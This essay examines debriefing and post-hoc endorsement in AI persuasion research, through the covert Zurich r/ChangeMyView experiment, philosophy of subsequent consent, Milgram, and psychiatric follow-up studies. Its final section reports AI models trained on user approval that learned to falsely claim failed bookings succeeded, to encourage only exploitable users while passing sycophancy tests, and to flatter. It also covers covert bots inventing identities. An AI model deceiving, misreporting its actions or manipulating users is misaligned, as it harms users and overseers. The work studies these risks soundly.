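
Suppose 18 of the 240 movers say they feel wronged. That is 7.5%, with a confidence interval of about 5% to 12%, and it could be as high as 18% if all 30 missing movers felt the same. The paper should give these figures next to the acceptance rate. It should also describe what the 18 people objected to, quoting them if they agree, and what the researchers did about it. If nobody reports feeling wronged, the researchers still can't conclude that nobody would. With no cases among 240 people, the true rate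 could be up to about 1.2%, and with no cases among 40, up to about 7%.

### A checklist for published studies

1. Does the paper give the mean belief at all three points for both the treated and the control group? Without the control group, ordinary drift looks like persuasion or forgetting.
2. Is the net shift clearly above zero? If not, ignore any retention percentage.
3. Does retention come from everyone, or only from people selected because their ratings rose?
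4. How large was the margin for movers, did the researchers set it in advance, and how many people in the control group crossed it?
5. Can you find separate figures for endorsement of the belief, endorsement of the method, and both? Check what happened to "unsure" and middle answers.
6. Are the debrief and the exact questions available to read?
7. How many people left between the second rating and the endorsement items? Add them to the total, count them first as rejecting and then as accepting, and see whether the conclusion survives.
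8. If the paper says that a debrief changed nothing or that two groups were the same, look for limits set in advance and an interval that lies inside them.
9. Do the researchers show how many people moved in each direction after the debrief, including any who ended up below their baseline?
10. Which results did they plan to report, and do they explain any departures from the plan?
11. Does the paper say how many people felt wronged and why, or does it stop at the majority?

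## Disclosure after covert persuasion on r/ChangeMyView

People in laboratory persuasion experiments know that they are in a study, so researchers can debrief them before they leave. In late 2024, a team from the University of Zurich began using AI accounts to argue with Reddit users who did not know they were in a study. The Reddit users could first learn of it months later, from a public post by the forum's volunteer moderators. Nobody appears to have asked the people whose views had changed whether they still accepted the change.

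### The forum and the experiment

r/ChangeMyView is a Reddit forum with about 3.8 million users, who post opinions and invite others to argue against them. Every direct reply has to challenge some part of the opinion. If a reply leads the original poster to reconsider or modify their view, they award it a delta (∆).

Someone can award a delta without switching sides. *Change My View?* (2026), a study of persuasion on the forum, distinguishes full reversals from modifications and from concessions, in which posters acknowledge a good point without fully changing their minds. In one discussion in the Zurich team's draft, *Can AI Change Your View?*, the original poster wanted higher pay for teachers of in-demand subjects. The poster awarded a delta with thanks for raising "factors that I previously ignored", but may well still have wanted the higher pay.

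The experiment ran from November 2024 to March 2025. According to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*, the AI accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 deltas. The team started with 34 accounts, but shadow-bans, which hide an account's posts from other users, stopped 21 of them within two weeks.

The researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, the AI received only the post. In the personalized condition, it also received another model's guesses about the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, based on their last 100 posts and comments. In the community-aligned condition, the replies came from a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained on comments that earned deltas. The system wrote 16 candidate replies to each post, and an AI judge chose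 one through a knockout tournament. The researchers say they reviewed every comment for harmful content.

Many of the comments relied on invented identities and experiences. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* describes one account that claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape, another that wrote "as a Black man" against the Black Lives Matter movement, and a third that claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) used an AI model to label 1,532 of the comments, which the moderators had released. They found that 65% appealed to personal experience and 43% claimed an identity in the first person, though this could be as ordinary as a job.

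These identities make the disclosure more important than an ordinary label saying that an AI wrote something. Someone persuaded by a shelter worker's account of what she had seen loses that evidence on learning that she didn't exist. Readers can still check a general argument, such as one about teachers' pay, after learning that an AI wrote it.

### Three to six times as persuasive?

The experiment's best-known claim is that the AI was three to six times as persuasive as people. In the draft, personalized replies earned a delta 18% of the time, generic replies 17% and community-aligned replies 9%, compared with 3% for human replies. The draft is anonymous, unpublished and not peer reviewed.

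The comparison between AI and human replies is also open to doubt, because the team randomized posts only among the three kinds of AI reply. The AI also skipped posts that required knowledge of events after 2023, while people could answer any post they liked.

A bigger problem is that posters often delete their posts. The AI had commented on 1,061 posts by the time of the draft, but the team excluded those that were later deleted, leaving 478. If people who delete their posts are harder to persuade, excluding them inflates the AI's measured success rate. The draft doesn't state whether the human baseline also excludes deleted posts. Across all 1,783 comments, the AI earned 137 deltas, a rate of about 8%, nearly three times the human baseline. That rate could be too low, since the total may include comments that the shadow-bans hid. The AI may still have been more persuasive than the average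 commenter, but the size of its advantage is very uncertain.

### From the ethics review to the announcement

An ethics committee at the University of Zurich reviewed the study in 2024 and called it "exceptionally challenging". According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the committee advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and fully comply with the platform's rules. The forum's rules ban undisclosed AI comments, so the team could not have complied with them without changing the study. The draft says the committee approved the study, but the university says the committee's assessments are recommendations with no legal force.

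The moderators also complained that the team had later switched to personalized arguments without another ethics review. In the prompt for guessing people's characteristics, the team told the model that users had "provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data", although none of them had.

In the draft, written while the accounts were still active, the researchers promised to disclose the experiment to the community afterwards. They wrote to the moderators on March 17, 2025, after they finished collecting data. The moderators complained to the university and asked it to block publication. The university replied that the lead researcher had received a formal warning, but that the risks were minimal and suppressing the results would be disproportionate.

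According to the Coalition for Independent Technology Research's *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025), the moderators announced the experiment to the forum on April 26, after hearing that the project met the university's ethical standards.

Two days later, Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and said the company was preparing formal legal demands. Reddit banned the accounts. Within days of the announcement, the university told journalists that the researchers had voluntarily decided not to publish.

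The university also promised to investigate, make its review process stricter and coordinate with online communities before future experiments. By late May the researchers had apologized, and Reddit was doing more to verify that users are human, according to Marketplace's *Controversial Reddit AI study raises wider ethical concerns* (2025). It is unclear what came of the investigation or the legal demands, or whether any regulator took up the case.

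### The announcement as a debrief

The moderators' announcement was the closest most people in the experiment got to a debrief. It quoted a note in which the researchers admitted using AI, explained why they had hidden this and apologized for breaking the forum's rules. The moderators also gave examples of the invented identities and listed the AI accounts so people could check whether they had talked with one. Reddit later allowed the moderators to release an archive of the comments.

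All of this required people to come across the announcement and check for themselves. No public report of the case mentions individual messages to the people who had awarded deltas. These shouldn't have been difficult to send, because the accounts had replied to those people directly and deltas are public.

The table compares the announcement with a laboratory debrief.

| In a laboratory debrief | On r/ChangeMyView |
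|---|---|
| The researchers tell each participant | The moderators told the whole forum in one post |
| The disclosure comes straight after the dialogue and the second rating | It came between 40 days and nearly six months after the conversation |
| Participants learn the study's purpose | The announcement quoted the researchers' explanation |
| Participants learn the AI's instructions and tactics | The researchers released some prompts, but the public archive doesn't show which condition a comment belonged to |
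| Participants learn which claims were false | The moderators exposed invented identities, but there are no reports of corrections to other claims |
| Participants can ask questions | The researchers answered some comments from an anonymous account |
| Participants can withdraw their data | There are no reports of such an offer |
| Participants rate their belief again | Nobody asked them to |

The missing condition labels are a serious gap. Someone who had awarded a delta could find the AI's reply in the archive but couldn't tell whether a model had first searched their posting history to guess their age and politics. Knowing this could easily determine whether they accept the method.

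The moderators had to write the announcement while pursuing a complaint against the researchers. They called the experiment "unauthorized" and condemned it as psychological manipulation. They had good reason to object, but asking users right after that post whether they still accepted their changed beliefs would partly have measured the effect of its language. A debrief from the researchers might have been too gentle. A plainly worded announcement agreed by both sides, with the moderators' objections in a separate post, would have been a better basis for the question.

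Laboratory experiments with similar deception can protect participants much better. People in *The Hidden Puppet Master* consented to a study beforehand, and the researchers avoided situations with extreme or illegal harms. In the conspiracy experiments, according to *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), the consent form warned people that some information might be inaccurate. Before participants left, both teams also debriefed those they had misled.

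In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva, says that researchers who study people without prior consent should at least tell them as soon as possible that the study took place, explain why nobody asked for their consent, and let them opt out of having their data used. The announcement explained the lack of consent, but it came too late, since the team had finished collecting data at least 40 days before anyone on the forum learned of the study. There is no sign that the team let participants opt out.

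The decision not to publish doesn't fully make up for the lack of an opt-out, because the draft is still in circulation and Jaidka and Ahmed have published research using the archive. They point out that the archive contains only AI-written comments and no personally identifiable information, but some of the comments quote the people being answered, who had no say in whether those exchanges became research data.

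### The evidence on endorsement

The deltas show that up to 137 people approved of something in the AI's replies before they knew an AI had written them. They thought they were reading another person's honest views and real experiences, so even a sincere delta can't count as endorsement after a debrief.

The comments people wrote after the announcement aren't much better as evidence. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* reports that the announcement drew about 1,500 comments within days. Even if everyone who had awarded a delta had left one comment, they would account for only about one in eleven. The others came from people with strong enough opinions to write, and the AI had presumably never persuaded most of them of anything.

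Nobody appears to have published a survey of the people who awarded deltas, or a systematic count of how users reacted. Jaidka and Ahmed analyzed what the AI wrote, not how people felt about it afterwards, but they do list the community's main objections, including the lack of consent, the impersonation and the unauthorized use of personal information. Some members also asked how the researchers knew that the accounts had been talking with people rather than with other bots, which matters here because any bot that awarded a delta could not be debriefed.

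Reader comments on Retraction Watch's report show how widely answers to an endorsement question could vary. One reader argued that AI authorship shouldn't matter, because an argument's effect depends on its words and everyone on the forum uses a pseudonym. Another wrote that they can only change their mind online if they feel they are talking to a person, and that widespread AI would make them "unpersuadable". A third doubted that views changed on the forum carry over into people's lives. None of them mentioned awarding a delta to one of the accounts, so we can't infer from their comments how the people who did would answer.

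### The researchers' defense

The researchers argued that they had to hide the AI to learn how persuasive it is in ordinary life. Earlier experiments often used paid participants who knew they were being observed. Someone who wants to manipulate a forum won't ask for consent first, so a study of people who have consented may give a poor idea of the danger. The team also chose a forum where people ask others to argue with them. They described the 10 to 15 posts a day from their accounts as negligible next to the forum's 7,000, according to The Washington Post's *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (2025).

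Realism is a fair reason to hide the AI during the conversation, but not to keep quiet afterwards. Earlier experiments show that a warning can change how people listen, and paid participants may care less about a topic than people who chose to post about it. But the team could have written to each poster a day later without affecting that poster's reply. Word would probably have spread through the forum and ended the experiment early, which may be why they waited. They could also have written to everyone on the day they stopped collecting data, when disclosure could no longer disrupt the experiment.

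The argument also does little to justify the invented trauma or the guesses about people's characteristics. Personalized replies, the most intrusive condition, did about as well as generic ones (18% and 17%). The researchers couldn't have known this in advance, but they could have tested the generic replies first and asked for another ethics review before profiling anyone.

Researchers can get some of the realism with participants' consent. *Outer Limits* (2026) describes a browser tool that places researcher-written posts and comments inside the real Reddit interface, where only participants see them. Participants can vote and reply as usual, but the tool stops this activity from reaching the community. They don't know that their votes aren't counted, so the researchers used ethics review and a full debrief. The tool isn't suitable for studying how people behave in their own feeds, so the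 Zurich team might have found it too artificial.

### The critics and the ethicists

Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the study "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". She rejected the idea that deceiving an online community without consent is low-risk. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research argued that the study had also wronged the groups whose members the AI impersonated, and that it gave companies another excuse to keep independent researchers out.

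The moderators told journalists that they were happy to work with researchers who ask first, and pointed to a list of studies the forum had taken part in. They also cited OpenAI, which had tested how persuasive its models were using a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without posting anything. That method deceives no one, but it can't show whether the original posters would have changed their minds.

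Peter G. Kirchschlaeger, an ethicist at the University of Lucerne, takes a stricter position in the university's *Tagesanzeiger* (2025). He thinks researchers must inform people clearly and comprehensively in advance and make sure they take part voluntarily. Read literally, this would rule out most of the laboratory experiments discussed so far, because their participants agreed to a study without knowing what the AI had been told to do.

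Other ethicists leave more room for deception. Angeliki Kerasidou of the University of Oxford told The Washington Post that research with high social value can sometimes justify deception, though she also called informed consent a cornerstone of ethical research. Hurst accepts that researchers can sometimes go without consent if they have no other way to answer an important question. In this case she would have required the moderators' permission and a debrief with a chance to opt out. She doubts the study counted as low-risk once the AI posed as a trauma therapist, but admits that a committee might not have foreseen this.

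Neither of them defends what the team did, and it is hard to find an independent ethicist who does. Among ethics bodies, the university's own committee came closest to defending it. The committee had reviewed the study and thought the results were too important to suppress. It had an obvious interest in playing down the harm, though it also issued a warning and promised stricter reviews.

Logan MacGregor, one of the moderators, judged the study more generously than many outsiders did. He felt violated, because he had come to the forum for "a safe human place for the exchange of ideas", but he also thought the researchers were right about the dangers of AI and probably meant well. Someone with such mixed views couldn't express both sides if asked only whether they approve of the study.

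### Debriefing people who only read the comments

An AI in a laboratory can usually influence only the people it talks with, but anyone can read a conversation on a forum. The team's accounts collected more than 10,000 points of karma, Reddit's measure of reputation, which comes mostly from other users' votes. Many of those votes probably came from people who only read the comments. Some of these readers may also have changed their minds, and nobody knows who they are.

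A public announcement is the only practical way to reach such readers, but it won't reach everyone. Someone who read a comment in December and stopped visiting the forum in January would probably have missed it. A notice on each affected discussion would help, because people who return to the discussion or find it later through a search engine would see the correction next to the comment. People whose posts were deleted are harder to reach that way, so the researchers should keep their usernames long enough to write to them directly.

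Telling a community about covert AI can also do harm. Sara Gilbert, research director of Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether people would still trust that they aren't talking with bots, and whether the forum can serve its purpose if they don't. People may doubt thousands of honest strangers, including real survivors of sexual assault describing their experiences. Publishing the complete list of accounts was one of the best parts of this disclosure because it let people see which comments to distrust.

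The moderators were right to tell users about the experiment. It had already given them a reason for distrust, and they were entitled to know about it. But researchers should weigh this harm when they plan a study, because no debrief can remove it.

Hurst compares the moderators to a school's administration, whose permission researchers need before studying the pupils. The moderators say they would have refused. If the researchers had asked, they would have had to move the study elsewhere, but the moderators would not have had to explain to the forum an experiment they had never agreed to.

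### Why the deltas can't show retention

Nobody can calculate retention from this experiment, because the researchers counted deltas instead of collecting belief ratings. A delta is a yes-or-no signal given before the disclosure. It doesn't show how much a poster's view changed, and the count leaves out posters whose views changed slightly but who didn't award one.

A follow-up could have measured endorsement, though not retention. With the moderators' agreement, an independent team could have sent private messages to everyone who had awarded a delta to one of the accounts. Those who agreed would have seen their own conversation and an explanation of how the AI had produced its reply, then answered separate questions about the belief and the method.

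The same team would also need to ask people who had awarded deltas to human commenters in those months whether they still accept the change, because people may find an argument less convincing after several months, whoever wrote it. If 70% of those persuaded by humans still accept their new view and 50% of those persuaded by the AI do, the difference gives only a rough idea of how much the disclosure mattered, because people hadn't been randomly assigned to human or AI replies.

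A low response rate could easily make the result unreliable. Suppose the 137 deltas came from 137 people, 50 of them reply, and 30 of those accept their new view. That is 60% of those who replied, but the figure for all 137 could be anywhere from 22% to 85%, depending on the views of the other 87. The angriest people might refuse to deal with researchers again, and people who had conceded only a minor point might not bother to reply.

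## What approval after the fact can justify

Even if everyone the AI accounts persuaded on Reddit had later accepted their new view, that might not have made the deception acceptable. Philosophers and psychiatrists have argued since the 1970s about whether people can make an intrusion legitimate by approving of it afterwards. Most of them were writing about parents and doctors, but their arguments also help clarify what an endorsement rating can justify.

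### The argument for later consent

The idea began as a justification for restricting children. Gerald Dworkin, in *Paternalism* (1972), compared a parent's restrictions to a bet that the child will eventually see they were wise, and called this "future-oriented consent". For adults, he instead asked what restrictions fully rational people would agree to in advance, as a kind of insurance against their own worst decisions.

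Rosemary Carter did extend it to adults, first in a master's thesis, *A justification of paternalism* (1974), and then in an article, *Justifying Paternalism* (1977). Her argument has roughly four premises:

1. People have a right to do as they choose in their own affairs, so anyone who interferes with a person for her own good needs a justification.
2. She can give up that right in a particular case by consenting.
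3. She can consent afterwards as well as beforehand. It is enough if she would consent when asked, or on learning a relevant fact.
4. Her consent doesn't count if someone got it by "warping" her preferences, or if it depends on missing information or a logical error.

If the premises are true and the person consents later, the interference was justified. The last two premises require that she have the relevant facts before anyone relies on her answer, so they could almost serve as instructions for a debrief.

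The psychiatrist Alan Stone applied a similar idea to patients treated against their will. According to *Mental Health and Law*, Peele's (1976) review of Stone's book, the test in the "thank you" theory is whether a patient who has recovered his reason would say, "Thank you for incarcerating and treating me against my will." Stone saw that this required effective treatment. The theory also depends on the assumption that illness had distorted the patient's judgment and that treatment restored it, which is why his later opinion should outweigh his refusal.

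That assumption doesn't carry over to a persuasion study. A participant's judgment was presumably fine before she talked with the AI, and her later opinion deserves more weight only because the debrief has told her more. The AI also wasn't acting for her good. Carter defines a paternalistic act as coercive interference whose main purpose is the person's welfare. Dworkin, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, counts lying and withholding information as interference, which would cover a deceptive chatbot, but he still requires that the act be meant to benefit the person. An AI instructed to argue for closing a street would do so whether or not the closure helped her. So even if Carter and Stone are right about parents and doctors, their argument supports an AI's influence only by analogy.

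### Whether approval comes too late

The most common objection is that approval can't undo a wrong. Van De Veer (1979), in *Paternalism and Subsequent Consent*, found it "surpassingly mysterious" how someone could give up a right after another person had violated it. Gunderson (2008), in *Genetic Engineering and the Consent of Future Persons*, repeats the philosopher Tziporah Kasachkoff's example that if someone steals your property and you later approve, the theft doesn't become a loan. Gunderson adds that rights would protect people very little if others could ignore those rights and wait to see whether anyone minded. He considers later approval closer to forgiveness than to consent.

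Chwang (2009) gives the best reply in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*. He argues that consenting to something means not minding it, in the sense of giving up any claim to compensation, and that people can do this after the event as well as before. A graduate student once cited a draft of Chwang's and only then asked permission. Chwang didn't particularly want the citation, but he didn't mind it and said so.

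Being glad that something happened is different from not minding what someone did to bring it about. Chwang takes an example from Van De Veer in which thugs knock you out and you miss a plane that later explodes. You would be glad to have missed it, and you could still demand compensation from the thugs. This matters for endorsement ratings because "I'm glad I hold this view now" sounds like consent to what the AI did, even though the person may still object to it.

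Chwang's reply works less well for researchers deciding whether to run a study, because they have to act before anyone has answered. He describes two ways to judge them. The first is by whether each person actually consents later. Nobody can know that in advance, and someone who closes the browser before the debrief never answers. The second is by whether the researchers had good reason to expect consent. Chwang accepts that the justification then comes from the expectation, not the consent itself. If so, a favorable rating comes too late to justify the conversation, though it can show whether the expectation was accurate and help researchers plan the next study.

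The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism* comes to a similar view using a case where the person disapproves afterward. If you stop someone from crossing an unsafe bridge and he condemns you for it, you weren't wrong to stop him, provided you didn't know he would object, but you would be wrong to do it again.

Another objection is that later consent could excuse a man who forces sex on women because he expects them to approve afterwards. Chwang replies that in sexual matters a refusal at the time typically outweighs consent at another time, including consent given beforehand. He treats sex as a special case, but refusals seem to matter elsewhere too. If a participant tells a chatbot to stop trying to change her mind and it continues, her later acceptance of the belief shouldn't cancel that refusal.

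### When the influence produces the approval

An intervention can also cause the approval that is supposed to justify it. Cult members may raise their children to be grateful for a strict upbringing, but ordinary parents do this too. Chwang says brainwashing is different because it bypasses a person's reasoning, and he points out that it would also invalidate prior consent. He admits that he leaves the line between acceptable and unacceptable causes "nebulous".

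Persuasion by an AI is often close to that line. Suppose a chatbot changes a participant's mind by convincing her that quiet streets matter more than convenient parking. She may later judge the change by the standard the chatbot gave her. A debrief can correct a false figure, but it can't easily help her identify which of her values came from the conversation.

Chwang thinks a person's opinion from before the brainwashing should count for more than their opinion afterwards. To compare the two, researchers could describe the AI's method to a separate random group who never talk with it, and ask whether they would accept being persuaded that way. If 30% would accept it in advance and 60% of the people whose beliefs changed accept it afterwards, something about the experience probably raised approval, perhaps the AI's influence or the discovery that the conversation was harmless. But people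 who are easy to persuade may also be more forgiving, so the comparison can't establish the cause.

People also adapt to what they can't change. Chwang discusses two related biases he takes from the philosopher Peter Gardner: nostalgia softens memories, and some adults dismiss the suffering of their own childhoods. He replies that people can be just as unrealistic about the future, so prior consent has the same weakness. Even if the biases were more common afterwards, he argues, that would be a reason to use later consent more selectively, not to reject it.

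This is a reasonable defense of the principle, but interpreting an acceptance rate of 67% requires knowing how common the biases are. A participant can still drop a belief, so she has less to adapt to than a patient who can't undo three weeks in hospital. But she can't undo the deception, so adaptation may raise acceptance of the method more than acceptance of the belief.

Kasachkoff also asked which opinion counts if someone keeps changing her mind. Chwang has no firm answer, but he cites Joel Feinberg's proposal to go by the decision the person made most voluntarily. In an endorsement study, that is probably the answer she gave after reading the debrief and her transcript without hurrying, which may not be her latest answer.

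### Evidence of harm and permission

Some of this disagreement comes from treating two uses of approval as one. Approval can be evidence that someone wasn't harmed, just as a patient's report that a wound no longer hurts is evidence, though not proof, that it has healed. Many such reports also help a doctor predict how the next patient will do.

Approval can also serve as permission, which changes what someone else may do. Only the person affected can give it. If 90 of 100 participants accept what an AI did to them, researchers have fairly good evidence that the study does little harm, but they have no permission from the other ten.

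The best-known dispute of this kind followed Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments at Yale in the early 1960s. Participants thought they were giving a stranger increasingly strong electric shocks, but the stranger was an actor and the shocks were fake. In 1964 the psychologist Diana Baumrind criticized Milgram for exposing people to severe distress that could damage their self-respect and trust in authority. She doubted that a friendly reconciliation at the end could undo such harm.

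Milgram answered by citing a questionnaire he had mailed to participants. About 84% of those who replied were glad or very glad to have taken part, 15% were neutral and just over 1% were sorry. Since 92% replied, between 77% and 85% of all participants must have been glad, so missing answers can't explain the result.

The wording is a bigger problem. The item began, "Now that I have read the report, and all things considered", and the report was Milgram's own account of the research. The item was about taking part, not about the deception or the pressure to continue. A participant could therefore be glad in the way Van De Veer's traveler is glad to have missed the plane. The answers are decent evidence that few people felt lasting regret, but they don't rebut Baumrind's complaint about how Milgram had treated participants, which would stand even if everyone had been glad.

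The psychologist Gina Perry later found in Milgram's archive that most participants left the laboratory without learning that the shocks were fake, and that many learned the truth only from the report mailed months later. Milgram had written that every participant at least learned that the victim hadn't received dangerous shocks, but participants could know that and still believe the shocks were real. The study received a high rating despite this poor debriefing, so researchers can't use such a rating to show that they debriefed people properly.

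### What psychiatric patients said later

Stone's theory makes a testable prediction. Schwartz, Vingiano and Perez (1988), in *Autonomy and the right to refuse treatment*, asked 24 patients about medication that staff had given them against their will. At discharge, 17 (71%) said that staff had been right to override their refusal and should do so again if necessary. With so few patients, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 51% to 85%.

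A second study found less agreement. Beck and Golowka (1988), in *A study of enforced treatment in relation to Stone's “thank you” theory*, began with 104 patients in a state hospital and interviewed 60 of them again at discharge. Nearly two-thirds of the 60 were involuntary patients who had at first doubted that hospital would help, and 15 of these, about 40%, now thought it had. If the 44 patients without a second interview included a similar proportion of such patients, the share of the whole group who changed their minds could be anywhere from under a quarter to nearly two-thirds.

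Researchers sometimes check whether the people they lose resemble those who remain. *Coercion and Treatment Satisfaction Among Involuntary Patients*, which measured satisfaction four times over a year, compared the patients it followed with all those who were eligible, using details such as age, diagnosis and length of stay, and reports no substantial differences. That is useful, but two patients who match on these details can feel very differently about being locked up, and the angrier one may be less willing to give an interview.

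*Patients' Revisions of Their Beliefs About the Need for Hospitalization* reports the most relevant finding for persuasion studies, which is that some patients later decided they had needed hospital without changing their minds about how doctors had got them there. Patients felt just as coerced at follow-up as at admission, and their attitudes to hospitalization didn't become more positive. Those whom doctors had coerced didn't seem grateful, even if they now thought they had needed to be there.

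Schwartz and colleagues describe the patients who kept objecting as highly grandiose, in psychotic denial and responding poorly to treatment. This may well be accurate, but if doctors take agreement as a sign of recovery and disagreement as a sign of illness, no patient's answer can count against the treatment. Researchers could make the same mistake by assuming that participants who reject an AI's influence must have misunderstood the debrief. They should apply the same comprehension checks to participants who accept the change as to those who reject it.

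### What research rules require

Research ethics starts from consent given beforehand. The Nuremberg Code, written after the Nazi experiments, states that "the voluntary consent of the human subject is absolutely essential" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Informed Consent*). Taken literally, this leaves little room for deception. Later rules allow some, but researchers must justify it before the study and debrief participants afterward.

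The American Psychological Association's ethics code lets psychologists deceive participants only if the study has significant value and there is no feasible alternative. They may not deceive people about anything likely to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. They must debrief participants, preferably when each person finishes taking part and no later than the end of data collection, and let them withdraw their data. Psychologists must meet all of these requirements, including justifying the deception, even if participants are pleased with the study.

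In the United States, the Common Rule, the federal regulations on research with people, exempts some brief and harmless behavioral studies of adults from most of its requirements. If such a study involves deception, it is exempt only if participants agree in advance to be misled about its purpose or kept unaware of it. Other deceptive studies need an ethics committee to waive or alter the usual consent requirements. The committee must find, among other things, that the study poses minimal risk and would be impracticable without the waiver or alteration. Where appropriate, participants must also receive more information afterwards.

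Endorsement ratings from an earlier study can still help a committee predict harm. To qualify for the exemption, researchers must have no reason to think that participants will find the study offensive or embarrassing. They would have a reason if a fifth of the people in an earlier study with the same chatbot said they felt wronged, but if hardly anyone did, the committee would have some evidence that the next group won't mind. The new participants must still agree for themselves, whatever earlier participants said.

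Emergency medicine comes closest to accepting consent after the fact. A person with a severe head injury can't agree to a trial, and the treatment may have to start within minutes. Some countries allow deferred consent, in which doctors enroll the patient and ask the patient or a relative later. US rules instead permit certain emergency trials without consent, under strict conditions that include consulting the community beforehand. Researchers must then inform the patient or family as soon as they can and let them withdraw. Chwang mentions emergency research as something later consent might justify. But in practice, the later answer determines whether the patient stays in the trial. It can't authorize a drug the patient has already received, and an ethics committee has to approve the trial before anyone knows what the patients will say.

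Relying on approval after the fact is harder to justify in most persuasion studies, because their participants are conscious and can agree to some deception in advance, as those in the book-choice experiments did.

### Keeping the belief and resenting the method

Suppose the participant who went from 40 to 65 on the street closure still accepts the change after the debrief, but mostly rejects the way the AI argued, because it left out the effect on older people.

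Her acceptance of the belief is some evidence that holding it doesn't harm her. The researchers have no reason to push her back to 40, and doing so would be another attempt to influence her. But she hasn't given even the kind of consent that Chwang defends, because she minds what the AI did. If the researchers reported only that she "endorsed the change", they would be using her opinion about the street to answer her complaint about how the AI treated her.

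The endorsement items can't show whether she has dropped the complaint, since she might dislike the method without wanting anything done about it. Researchers could ask her directly:

> Do you think we owe you anything because of the way the AI argued, such as an apology, a correction or the deletion of your data? (Yes, no, unsure)

A "no" from someone who has understood the debrief is closer to what Chwang means by consent than a high rating is, but it would cover only that person's own conversation.

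Researchers who want permission should ask participants about future persuasion. The 17 patients in the study by Schwartz and colleagues said both that staff had been right to override them and that staff should do so again if necessary. The second answer is consent in advance, like that of Odysseus in Dworkin's example, who ordered his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore his later pleas to be set free. A participant who now knows how the AI works could agree, or refuse, to let it argue with her that way again without a warning. The participant in the street example would probably refuse, even though she still supports the closure.

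## Using the ratings to evaluate or train an AI system

AI developers could use endorsement ratings to choose which model to release, to monitor a model already in use, or to train the next one. Ratings that are good enough for comparing two models may be unsuitable for training, because training pushes a model towards whatever raises its score, including behaviour that exploits flaws in how people give the ratings.

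### Comparing, monitoring and training

Comparing models is the least demanding use of the ratings. Evaluators randomly assign people to one of two models and use the same topics, endorsement items and rules for writing the debrief for both. Politeness then has little effect on the comparison if it raises both models' ratings about equally. Unequal debriefs are a bigger problem. If one company shows the evaluators its model's instructions and another refuses, the second company's model will get a vaguer debrief and probably a higher rating.

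Comparing versions of a model can also become a mild form of unintended training if the developer releases the one with the best ratings. Suppose a developer tests ten versions on 200 movers each, and the true acceptance rate is 60% for all ten. The best-rated version will score about 65% by luck alone. Testing it again on new people would show that its lead was luck. But if one version really is better at getting people to accept changes they shouldn't, it will win the second test too, and the developer will release it.

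A developer monitoring a model after release has to keep the debrief and the questions the same as the model changes. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether the ratings changed because of the model, the debrief or the questions. The sample should be ordinary users, who mostly bring their own problems to the AI. In their conversations, usually nobody has given the AI a stance to argue for or measured what the user believed beforehand.

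Serious problems may also be too rare to appear in a small sample. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) estimated that 0.076% of conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs about reality. At that rate, a sample of 1,000 users has a 47% chance of including no such conversation. The developer would need about 3,900 users for a 95% chance of including at least one.

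The ratings need to be most reliable when they are used for training. If people tend to accept anything that comes with a compliment, training will reward the model for adding compliments. The ratings would also have to stay accurate for kinds of conversation that nobody has rated yet, because training can lead the model into them.

### What happened when developers trained on approval

Nobody appears to have trained a model on post-debrief ratings. The closest evidence comes from training on approval given without a debrief, such as thumbs-up clicks.

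In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, to earn positive feedback from users simulated by other AI models. In one setting, where a booking tool failed and the simulated user couldn't see the error, the model learned to claim that the booking had gone through. In therapy-style conversations, it learned to encourage users who wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs.

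The researchers then made only 2% of the simulated therapy users willing to reward such encouragement. The model learned to recognize these users from details about their background, and encouraged them while giving everyone else sensible advice. Its scores on standard tests for toxic language and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) were no different from the original model's, so a developer who relied on those tests would have missed the problem. The researchers had designed these users to be exploitable, so the experiment shows what training can do if such people exist but doesn't measure how common they are.

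Later evidence comes from real users, but it is messier. According to OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy*, an April 2025 update to GPT-4o added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The updated model flattered people so much that OpenAI withdrew it. In a passage quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the company said the changes had weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI had changed several things at once, so the clicks may not have been the only cause. Approval also failed as a way to evaluate the model. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that some testers thought the model seemed slightly "off", but the company launched it because users in a trial had rated it well.

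*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a paper on developing chat models for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, helps explain why a thumbs-up can mislead. Users often skipped the button after a clarifying question and typically pressed it at the end of a conversation, where flattery and good wishes are common. A model trained to predict these clicks therefore gave higher scores to long answers than to useful questions, and it also gave higher scores to flattery. The developers decided against training directly on its predictions and used them only as an extra score for ranking candidate replies.

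These accounts support the finding that training on approval can produce flattery. The targeting of susceptible users appears so far only in simulations.

### What users approved of in real conversations

Sharma and colleagues used AI models to classify 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for signs that Claude might distort a user's beliefs about reality, make moral judgments for them, or take over decisions that should reflect their own values. In some of the worst cases, Claude confirmed users' suspicions that relatives or government agencies were conspiring against them.

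Sharma and colleagues studied how people rate such conversations using a separate set of more than 500,000 in which users had clicked thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of these problems got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. So did conversations in which users showed signs of having actually adopted a false belief.

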